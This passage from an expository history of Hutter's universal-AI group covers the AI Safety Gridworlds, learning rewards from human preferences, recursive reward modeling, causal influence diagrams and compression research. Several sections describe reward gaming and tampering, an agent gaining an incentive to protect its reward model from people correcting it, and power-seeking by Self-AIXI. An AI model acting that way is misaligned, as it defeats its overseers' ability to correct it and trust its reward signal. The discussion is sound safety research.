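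In the whisky world, the same kind of learning is a handicap. Q-learning estimates how well the agent could do if it followed the best policy from then on, so it values drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold afterward. Rainbow drank the whisky, but when the researchers gave it Sarsa's update rule, it learned how badly it actually behaved after drinking and avoided the whisky. Q-learning ignores whatever might keep the agent from following its best policy, which makes the agent safe to interrupt but also means it fails to account for damage to itself.

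The other robustness worlds gave mixed results. After the lava moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Both learned to cross the island, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Against the enemy, A2C learned to choose at random. Rainbow got a similar effect by walking into a wall until an exploratory move happened to push it left or right, but this stopped working well once its exploration had nearly faded out.

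Leike and colleagues argue that specification problems deserve more attention than robustness problems. An agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem because doing so earns it more reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. This seems right, and it agrees with the 2017 theorem on corrupted rewards. An agent that observes only its reward can't distinguish putting a bucket over its head, which hides the dry plants, from finding a better way to water them.

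### How much of the gridworlds came from theorems

The table matches each world to earlier formal work, using the discussion that accompanies it.

| Gridworld | Earlier formal work | Authors from Hutter's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Proofs about interruptible learners, 2016 | Orseau |
| Side effects | Proposed penalties for large impacts | None |
| Absent supervisor | None | None |
| Boat race | Corrupted rewards, 2017 | Everitt, Orseau, Hutter, Legg |
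| Tomato watering | Agents that alter their own observations, 2011; corrupted rewards, 2017 | Orseau in both; Everitt, Hutter and Legg in the second |
| Whisky and gold | Agents that modify themselves, 2011 and 2016 | Orseau; Everitt and Hutter |
| Lava | Robust control theory | None |
| Friend or foe | Bandit problems with adversaries | None |
| Island | Safe exploration in Markov decision processes | None |

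Four of the nine environments have a predecessor in work by the group or its collaborators, but the match is loose. For example, the self-modification theorems assumed that the agent knows what a change to itself will do, while the agent in the whisky environment has to learn this. The boat environment came from an OpenAI report about a real video game. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggested the tomato environment, and the supervisor environment was joint work with Max Harms and others at MIRI.

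AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) also lacks a theorem from the Canberra group in two places where a reader might expect one. The enemy's room closely resembles matching pennies, which Leike had studied with reflective oracles in 2016, but the paper's discussion of that room relies on bandit research. The theorem that agents which try everything will eventually destroy themselves would have suited the island environment, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved it only in 2020.

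Researchers still use the gridworlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models receive the grids and their available moves as text but are told nothing about goals or rewards. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds versions set in ordinary software work, such as moving a database.

### Learning a reward from human judgments

Leike's most influential work at DeepMind, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), had come out five months earlier. The researchers trained agents on tasks where the environment gives no reward. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg at DeepMind.

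The agent starts by acting more or less at random. The program cuts the agent's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its output becomes the agent's reward. As the agent improves, the person judges new clips, and the reward model keeps learning from those judgments.

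If the reward model gives clips A and B total rewards of $R_A$ and $R_B$, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} .$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in rating into a chance of winning. People make careless mistakes, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the probability to 0.71. If the person prefers B, training raises B's total relative to A's.

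On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder: with 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback beat those trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. It also took only 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

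The method required human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. People took about five hours to judge 5,000 pairs. At the US minimum wage, that labor would cost $36, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

The method also failed in some test runs where a program that knew the true score stood in for the human judges and compared only clips from the start of training. The reward model was therefore not trained on the agent's later behavior. One agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

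None of this seems to come from universal AI. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the basic approach of Riad Akrour and others, who had learned rewards from human preferences in much simpler tasks since 2011, and that their way of asking for comparisons is close to one from 2012. They cite no work on AIXI and nothing by Hutter, and Orseau's part was to read a draft. Their method does resemble the information-seeking agents in one way, because it trains several reward models and people are asked to compare the pairs on which the models disagree most. But that idea also came from elsewhere, and it made the results worse in some tasks.

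Developers later adapted the method to train language models as assistants, so it probably affected the industry more than anything else a former member has worked on. Leike's training in reinforcement learning theory may well have helped, but he could have received it at many other universities.

### Agents that help people to judge agents

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), Leike, Everitt and Legg, with Krueger and two others, proposed extending the method to tasks that people can't judge unaided. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

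Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole novel to give the agent a single reward. But other agents could summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can judge the results directly, so they can train these helpers with ordinary reward modeling. They can then use the helpers' reports to evaluate the novel-writing agent. That agent, or one like it, might in turn help people evaluate work on a harder task. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modeling and compare it to a company in which each manager evaluates only a few people.

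Nobody knew whether errors would build up from one stage to the next. If each stage kept 95% of what the user wanted and the losses compounded, only about 60% would remain after ten stages. Leike and colleagues hoped that some arrangement, such as having agents look for one another's mistakes, would shrink errors instead. The proposal is an instance of Christiano's earlier idea of iterated amplification, in which people train each system with the help of the previous one.

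Leike and colleagues draw on universal AI mostly when they discuss what could go wrong. They cite Orseau's result and Leike and Hutter's work on bad priors for the point that even an agent with a perfect reward model may stop exploring too early and so never learn to act well. They take from Everitt and Hutter the distinction between gaming a reward that has a loophole and tampering with whatever computes the reward. They also recommend asking people about situations the agent has never visited, as the corrupted-reward theorems suggest.

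One remedy, taken directly from Everitt's thesis, is that an agent that plans ahead should evaluate future outcomes with its current reward model, so that it gains nothing by altering the model. This is the "realistic" agent from the 2016 paper on self-modification, with a neural network in place of a utility function. It is the clearest case of a Canberra theorem leading to engineering advice, although the 2018 proposal contains no experiment that tests the remedy.

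Without these borrowings, the main idea would remain, but with fewer warnings. Leike and colleagues themselves give theory a modest role, describing answers to questions about the foundations of ideal agents as "intuition pumps" for practical work, not solutions. Their examples of progress on those questions include Leike's work on the grain of truth problem and Everitt's thesis.

### Diagrams of incentives

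Everitt stayed closer to the questions he had worked on in Canberra. He analyses agents with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect others. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its reward. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), he and his co-authors describe two kinds of incentive. An agent has a response incentive if it does better by adapting its decision to a variable, and an instrumental control incentive if it does better by influencing a variable as a means to reward.

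Consider a cleaning robot whose reward comes from a reward model that it is able to rewrite:

$$\text{spill} \to \text{camera image} \to \textbf{action} \to \text{floor} \to \textbf{reward}$$

$$\text{spill} \to \text{floor} \qquad\qquad \textbf{action} \to \text{later reward model} \to \textbf{reward}$$

The robot can't affect the spill, which has already happened, but it can respond to it through the camera. The robot might have an incentive to control anything on a path of arrows from its action to the reward. The floor is on one such path, as it should be, but the later reward model is on another, so the robot might tamper with it. If cleaning earns a reward of 0.8 and rewriting the model to approve of everything earns 1, the robot rewrites the model and leaves the floor dirty.

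The robot's designers can instead score the floor with the reward model as it was before the action. This removes the arrow from the later reward model to the reward. If the original model gives a dirty floor 0.1, rewriting the model earns 0.1 and cleaning still earns 0.8, so the robot cleans. But if the robot will act again tomorrow, there is a new path from the later reward model to tomorrow's action, and from there to the floor. The robot then has a reason to protect its reward model, even from people who want to correct it. This was also the main drawback of the realistic agent in 2016.

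Everitt published an analysis of reward tampering along these lines with Hutter, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar in 2021, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) cites it in a discussion of how to test present-day agents. The diagrams make the earlier arguments easier to apply because one can check for a path without solving the agent's planning problem. If there is no path, there is no control incentive, whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that there may be one. The analysis also depends on having the right diagram, which is much harder to draw when the agent is a language model than when it is a cleaning robot. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* points out that the analysis is descriptive, meaning that it gives the incentives implied by a diagram and doesn't measure how a running system behaves.

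Of the laboratory research, this line can most plausibly be traced to the Canberra group, because the questions Everitt used influence diagrams to study came from his work there and Hutter was a co-author. Influence diagrams themselves are older than the group.

### World models

Everitt has returned to general agents in recent papers with Jonathan Richens, a DeepMind colleague. ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* lists four of their joint papers from 2024 and 2025. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), their main 2024 result shows that an agent that performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, while the main 2025 result keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals.

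Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can follow instructions with up to $n$ steps in sequence. Its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out how the environment behaves. If $P$ is the true probability that some action leads to some state, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

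$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 when $n$ is 101, and 0.007 when $n$ is 10,001. The error can be much larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. For $P = 0.001$ and $n = 101$, it could be nearly five times the probability, so an agent can be quite competent and still know little about unlikely outcomes.

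The proof works by offering the agent choices. For instance, one can tell it to try a stiff door 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most 30 openings or more than 30. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. By changing the number 30 and noting where the agent switches, one can estimate how often the door opens. This works however the agent was built, unless it only cares about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

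Like universal AI, this work seeks a theorem about any sufficiently general agent, but its assumptions are different. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment and can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from the research group Dovetail, drops the assumption that the agent sees the full state and also allows agents that act partly at random, though the resulting world model is less accurate.

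Kim and Lee's AIQI does nearly as well as possible without a model of its environment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns agents that accept many different goals, because AIQI pursues a single reward.

### Whether language models try

AIXI always does its best to get reward, so nobody needs to ask how hard it tries. With language models the question makes sense. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a model actually uses:

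$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10%, but the model may measure as often as it likes. The researchers first test how accurately it estimates the height of a single block when given only that task, then use its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could build. If random choices give 15 cm, the simulation gives 18 cm and the model builds 17.1 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.7. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if its tower is as tall as the simulation predicts. The Legg-Hutter score counts only results and does not adjust for ability in this way.

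Most of the eight models they tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger job, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only a little. Those models are now several generations old, so the method matters more than the scores. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behaviour alone can mislead, since an agent that keeps failing may simply lack the ability, and also tests whether researchers can read information about the goal from the model's internal activity.

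### Leike at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, Leike applied the ideas from 2017 and 2018 to language models. In 2021 he and his colleagues trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing passages, then summarizing the summaries. People could judge each step without reading the book, as in the example of the fantasy novelist. In 2022 Leike and his colleagues used human comparisons of answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers also trained models to write critiques that helped people find flaws in a text.

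In 2023 his team used a small model to label examples and trained a much stronger model on those labels, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. The stronger model usually did better than the small one.

Leike has continued to work on alignment at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, its team trains the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless, tests its behavior in a wide range of circumstances, and builds safeguards around it. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken during tests and internal use. These actions are the same kind of problem as in the gridworlds, but they occurred in real systems, where researchers have no hidden score to consult.

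In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Evan Hubinger thanks Leike and Buck Shlegeris, both from the Canberra years, for comments. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Hubinger the company's alignment science lead. Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. This kind of research depends on experiments with trained models and makes little use of a theory of ideal agents.

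### The other people on DeepMind's safety team

The preference experiments, the gridworlds and the 2018 proposal had 13 authors in total. Four came from Hutter's circle, and only Leike and Everitt had studied in Canberra. Only Leike, Legg and Martic worked on all three.

Other early members of DeepMind's safety team had different backgrounds. Krakovna was a statistician from Harvard who had helped found the Future of Life Institute. She lists side effects, specification gaming and power-seeking among her past research topics. The Canberra group had no theorem about side effects. Ortega had studied decision-making and information theory at Cambridge. In 2010 he and Daniel Braun had proposed a form of Thompson sampling for general environments, six years before the Canberra group's proof about it, so an interest in universal agents didn't have to come from Hutter.

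Geoffrey Irving, who later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, came from OpenAI, where he had proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Irving writes that he mostly brought different tools and intuitions, in particular a better sense for numerical algorithms. Later leaders of DeepMind's safety work include Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both came from the University of California, Berkeley.

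## Neural networks tested against universal prediction at DeepMind

Hutter's closest colleagues at DeepMind mostly studied prediction rather than safety. They wanted to know how closely an ordinary neural network can approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, the half of AIXI that forecasts what will happen. Hutter, Legg, Veness, Orseau and Catt worked on this with Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya, Grégoire Delétang, Anian Ruoss and other DeepMind researchers. The question became more pressing as language models improved, because those models also learn by predicting what comes next.

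### Predicting and compressing

Any good predictor can serve as a good file compressor. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, does the conversion. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, divides that part in the same way for the following symbol, and so on. At the end it sends a binary number that picks out the remaining interval. Each bit halves the range, so a symbol with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. The whole message costs

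$$\sum_t \log_2 \frac{1}{\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

bits, plus one or two for rounding, where $\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the predicted probability of symbol $x_t$ given the earlier ones. The receiver runs the same predictor and reverses the steps.

This sum is also the log loss, which developers minimize when they train a language model on text. A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding "a" to a file makes the compressed version 3 bits longer and adding "b" makes it 5 bits longer, this implies probabilities in the ratio of 1/8 to 1/32, or 80% and 20% if there are no other symbols.

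Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal compressor in this sense. It needs at most 1,000 more bits than any predictor with a 1,000-bit program, however long the file is. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), text compression as a test of intelligence goes back to 1999. Since 2006, Hutter has offered prize money for compressing a fixed part of Wikipedia.

### Language models as compressors

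Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with existing language models. The largest was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested the models on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
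|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla had to work in pieces of 2,048 bytes, while these figures for the four conventional programs are for whole files. It still produced the smallest files in the first three columns. (The paper's abstract has even better figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%, but its results table has the ones above, as does the group's own later review.)

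The speech result is the most surprising. Chinchilla was trained on internet text and books, so it must have learned most of the regularities of recorded sound from the piece it was compressing. The small network couldn't do this, and it more than doubled the size of the sound file.

The results in the last column are much worse for Chinchilla because they count the model's size. The receiver needs a copy of the model, and 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 GB. On text, Chinchilla saves about 15% of the original size compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress nearly a terabyte before the savings matched the size of the model. Solomonoff's theory also counts the length of the program, and by that standard Chinchilla is a very poor explanation of one gigabyte of Wikipedia. Counting every parameter may be too strict, though. One could instead train a network on the file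 while compressing it, and then the receiver would need only the training program.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks that save more space by compressing data than their own parameters take up. Some networks with up to 20 million parameters did, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data seems to appear between 20 million and a billion parameters, although the mix of training data may also matter.

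### Why varied training leads to Bayesian prediction

The group attributes Chinchilla's success with speech to the variety of its training data. Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, half from fair coins and half from trick coins that always land heads. Of every 16 sequences, about 9 start with three heads: all 8 from trick coins and 1 of the 8 from fair coins. In 8.5 of those 9, on average, the fourth toss is also heads. To minimize log loss, the network therefore has to predict heads with probability 8.5/9, or about 0.94, as Bayes' rule does.

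The network has learned a procedure for inferring which coin probably produced the sequence, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it and its parameters don't change while it processes a new sequence. When a language model adapts to a text in this way, researchers call it in-context learning. In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg and Veness, generalized the argument. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the training sources, weighted by how often each one appears.

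This assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training finds it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers compared trained networks with the exact Bayesian answer. In one, the networks predicted tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unannounced moments, and their total loss over 256 tosses was within about a hundredth of a bit of the exact algorithm's. In another, large networks matched context tree weighting, the method used in the 2009 Monte Carlo program, on the kind of data for which that method is optimal.

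### Training on random programs

By the same argument, a network trained on the outputs of all possible programs would become Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried a limited version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. The training data can be generated by running random programs on a universal Turing machine, without finding the shortest program for any output. If coin tosses determine the bits of the program, any particular 10-bit program has probability $2^{-10}$ of being chosen, which is its weight in the universal prior.

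Most random programs do nothing interesting, and some never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues cut every program off after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They also proved that making some programs more likely than others preserves universality, as long as every finite program keeps some probability and no infinite program has any. The new mixture is then the universal prior of some other universal machine. Favouring promising programs raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137.

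Dogmatic priors can trap agents but do little harm to systems that only predict, so the change of machine matters less here than the cut-offs. With a cut-off on running time, the mixture is no longer universal, and the theorem guarantees convergence only as the cut-offs go to infinity.

Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better. Networks of every size beat a loose benchmark based on the programs that produced the outputs, though the networks never saw those programs. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's own predictions, so how far the networks are from that ideal is unknown. Networks trained on random programs were also slightly more accurate than guessing on other algorithmic tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

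### Longer inputs

An earlier experiment had found one way in which networks fall short. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. A program that reverses a string doesn't need to be longer for 500 symbols than for 40, so a predictor that has found the rule should have no trouble with the longer inputs.

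The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory they need. Checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s needs only a fixed amount of memory, in this case one bit. Reversing a string needs a stack, in which only the top item is accessible. Repeating a string needs a tape that one can read at any point.

The researchers compared five types of network. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size internal state forward. One variant adds a stack, and another adds a tape. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate internal state, which lets it count. A Transformer, the type used in today's language models, processes the whole input at once. Each score below is the percentage of correct output symbols on the long inputs, for the best of at least ten training runs. Guessing scores 50%, or 20% for sorting.

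| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Repeat a string | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Tape | 50 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 52 |
| Sort symbols | Tape | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

If 90% counts as success, the plain recurrent networks solved 4 of the 15 tasks, those with a stack solved 7, and those with a tape solved 11. This fits the hierarchy fairly well. The researchers looked inside some of the networks and found the expected methods. For instance, to reverse a string, a network with a stack put the symbols on the stack until the input ended, then took them off.

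LSTMs solved 5 tasks and Transformers only 2. Transformers could learn the short inputs perfectly, but more training data didn't help with the long ones. This is probably because a Transformer attaches a position code to each symbol, and the codes for later positions never appeared in training. The 2024 Transformers had the same problem, failing badly on 1,024 symbols after training on 256, while context tree weighting works at any length.

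Delétang and colleagues suggested that this might mean hard limits to what larger models and more data can achieve. That claim now seems too strong. Their networks were trained from scratch and had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. A present-day agent can write and run a short program that reverses a string of any length, which gives it the external memory that the Transformers in the experiment lacked.

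### Rare sources

In October, Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network that is nearly perfect on average can still be useless on particular sources. They used AI tools to develop the proofs. They were not part of the group, though Hutter commented on their work.

Their construction uses a source with a fixed output and a weight of one in a million in the ideal mixture. The mixture also gives the beginning of that output a probability of about one in a million. The construction changes the ideal predictor so that, after this beginning, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 1,000 bits. The beginning appears in about one in a million sequences, so the change raises the average loss by at most 0.001 bits. But on the source itself, all 1,000 predictions are no better than chance.

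If the network's loss, averaged over all sources, is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal, its extra prediction error on a source with weight $w$ can still be as high as roughly $\eta/w$. With universal weights, this worst case doubles for every extra bit of the source's complexity. A good benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that the network will do well on unusual tasks. Training more on important tasks lowers the worst case for them. If a family of such tasks makes up 1% of the training data, the worst case is roughly $100\,\eta$ for the family as a whole, however rare its members used to be.

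Li and Teng deliberately built this worst case, and real networks may fail in less clear-cut ways. It still weakens the inference that a network whose loss is close to the best possible is also close to Solomonoff induction.

### Are language models approximately universal?

Genewein and colleagues argue that large language models are best understood as approximate Bayesian predictors, and are among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far. Training on text, code and mathematics resembles training on the outputs of a huge variety of programs, with a strong bias towards the ones people care about. This would explain why a model trained only to predict can learn a new task from a few examples. Other researchers have found similar behaviour in smaller networks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a Transformer's predictions on regression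 problems became nearly identical to the Bayesian ones after three or four examples.

The theory also explains some limits of prompting. A prompt works as evidence, so a coin predictor given 70 heads and 30 tails will predict about 70% heads. No prompt can guide the model to a kind of source that was missing from its training. A prompt also usually cannot prepare the model for a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, because more evidence pushes the model towards one or the other.

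There is also direct evidence against the Bayesian reading. A Bayesian's forecast shouldn't change on average when the next observation comes in. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60%, and would raise this to 70% after heads and lower it to 45% after tails. The average forecast after the toss is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, the same as before. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply, correctly, that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the end of perfect training, but this makes the claim hard to refute, since any deviation can count as approximation error.

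The theory also guarantees nothing about data unlike the training data, and nobody can say precisely what counts as unlike the whole internet. When a language model handles a new problem, it may be because its training data included something similar, or because the network's design happens to favour reasonable predictions. Only the first explanation is Bayesian. The case for approximate Bayesian prediction is therefore strong for small networks on known sources, where researchers can check the answer. For large language models, it plausibly explains why in-context learning exists, but nobody has measured how close they come to Solomonoff induction.

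### From predicting to acting

Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions, replaces most of AIXI's planning search with learning. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), gave it a mixture of policies for these predictions, alongside AIXI's mixture of environments. The agent rates an action $a$ after history $h$ by

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a) ,$$

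where $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected reward in environment $\nu$ from taking $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights of policies and environments. It then takes the action with the highest rating. In other words, it chooses only its next action and assumes that it will behave as usual afterwards.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's tends to zero when both are judged under the mixture of environments. As it acts, Self-AIXI learns to predict its own improved behaviour, which makes its ratings more accurate and its next choices better. They also show that the agent inherits AIXI's maximal Legg-Hutter score. However, because it approaches AIXI, it also acquires AIXI's weaknesses, including the tendency to stop exploring.

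The proof needs an assumption about how the agent predicts its own actions. Without it, for example, an agent might repeatedly choose between a reward of 0.5 on the left and a room on the right with a lever worth 1. It knows all this, but gives itself only a 20% chance of pulling the lever. Going right then seems to be worth 0.2, so it always goes left and never finds out that it would have pulled the lever. The random exploration that Kim and Lee later added solves this problem. The agent pulls the lever whenever it enters the room by chance, so it eventually learns to expect this and goes right on purpose.

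*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that the same agent, Self-AIXI, would naturally seek power, because both reward and curiosity favour situations with many options.

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind built a chess network that relies on learning in place of search. They trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games, with each position evaluated by the chess program Stockfish. The network did not search future moves during play, yet it solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles and reached a tournament rating of 2299. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, reached 2935. With that gap, the weaker player can expect about 2.5% of the points, so the network had learned much of what Stockfish finds by searching, but far from all of it.

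A predictive model can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. For example, a model might learn from records of an expert who knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens that one. The model learns that the prize is behind whichever door the player opens. When it plays by itself, it opens a door at random and expects to find the prize there. AIXI avoids this mistake because its hypotheses take actions as given and predict only the responses. A language model can avoid it by training on the results of its own actions.

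Genewein and colleagues also describe tests in which leading models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but then played it badly. They considered such interactive tasks a persistent weakness as of early 2026. Even so, agents can now carry out long practical jobs. *From AGI to ASI* gives the example of agents translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

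### AIXI as the end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Legg, Hutter, Orseau and ten others, applies the theory to the future of AI. It places all machines on one scale by Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI at the top. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher. The paper describes it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

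They add that AIXI starts without any data, so the fair comparison is between AIXI and the method that trained a language model, or between the finished model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialized network may still do better on a particular benchmark. AIXI is sure to do better only as the range of tasks widens towards everything computable.

The paper does not use the score literally. It acknowledges that nobody can compute AIXI and that a "significant gap" remains between the theory and current practice. A single number also hides how uneven real systems are, with some abilities far above the human level and others below it.

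The scale gives a clear meaning to "more intelligent than any human organization", but it can't show that anyone will build such a system, because a theoretical maximum far above human level doesn't imply that physical machines can get anywhere near it. The report's case for that rests on practical advantages of computers, such as speed and the ability to copy a trained system exactly, and on recent trends. It estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which the authors round down to 10. None of these figures comes from universal AI, and the authors leave open how much intelligence each further tenfold increase would add.

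## The course, the 2024 textbook and its readers

Hutter taught a course on universal AI at ANU from 2010 to 2019 and gave versions of it in Munich, Helsinki and Zürich. He eventually had nearly 400 slides, enough for at least 30 hours of lectures. The contents of the course, and of the textbook he later wrote with two of his students, are good evidence of what the group thought worth teaching.

### The course in 2017

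Many people considered the course one of the hardest in computer science at the Australian National University, according to the university's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence COMP4620/COMP8620* (2017). Hutter posted a self-test online and warned that the course was probably too difficult for anyone who struggled with three or more of the questions.

The course reached agents late in the semester. The first week was an overview, with the opening chapter of Legg's thesis as reading. Students then spent two weeks on information theory, Kolmogorov complexity, Bayesian probability and Solomonoff's method of prediction. The fourth week covered two applications: minimum description length, a rule for choosing the model that gives the shortest code for the model and the data together, and a measure of how similar two objects are, based on how much knowing one helps to compress the other.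 Week six covered Bayesian sequence prediction and context tree weighting.

The course covered AIXI in week seven, together with the Monte Carlo program that approximates it. The next week was on the theory of rational agents, for which the reading list included the main chapter of Hutter's 2005 book, with the advice to "try" it. After a week on approximations and applications, the course ended with a discussion of philosophical questions.

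The set texts were Legg's thesis, Hutter's book and the Monte Carlo paper by Veness and colleagues. The newest was six years old. By 2017 the group had shown that AIXI can stop exploring too early and that a bad prior can ruin its performance, but none of the set texts covered the later result. No lecture had safety in its title, although Everitt, who was in the same group, was finishing a thesis on safety.

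For the main practical assignment, groups of five to eight students had about a month to build the Monte Carlo program. They started from a C++ skeleton and divided the modules and test games among themselves. The finished agent had to learn games such as tic-tac-toe, poker or Pac-Man from rewards alone. The project counted for 25% of the final mark, and each student's five-minute talk about their own part counted for another 10%. A theory assignment and a written exam made up the rest.

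Hutter also used the course to help choose students. He wrote that anyone who wanted to do a project with him would in practice have to excel in the course first.

### From the course to the book

The textbook's three authors had all taught at ANU. Elliot Catt had lectured on advanced AI there, and David Quarel had been a full-time tutor for two years before starting his doctorate. In his April 2022 thesis, Catt, then the first author, describes the book as complete and submitted for publication, and reports a major contribution to every chapter. Chapman & Hall published it in May 2024 as *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024).

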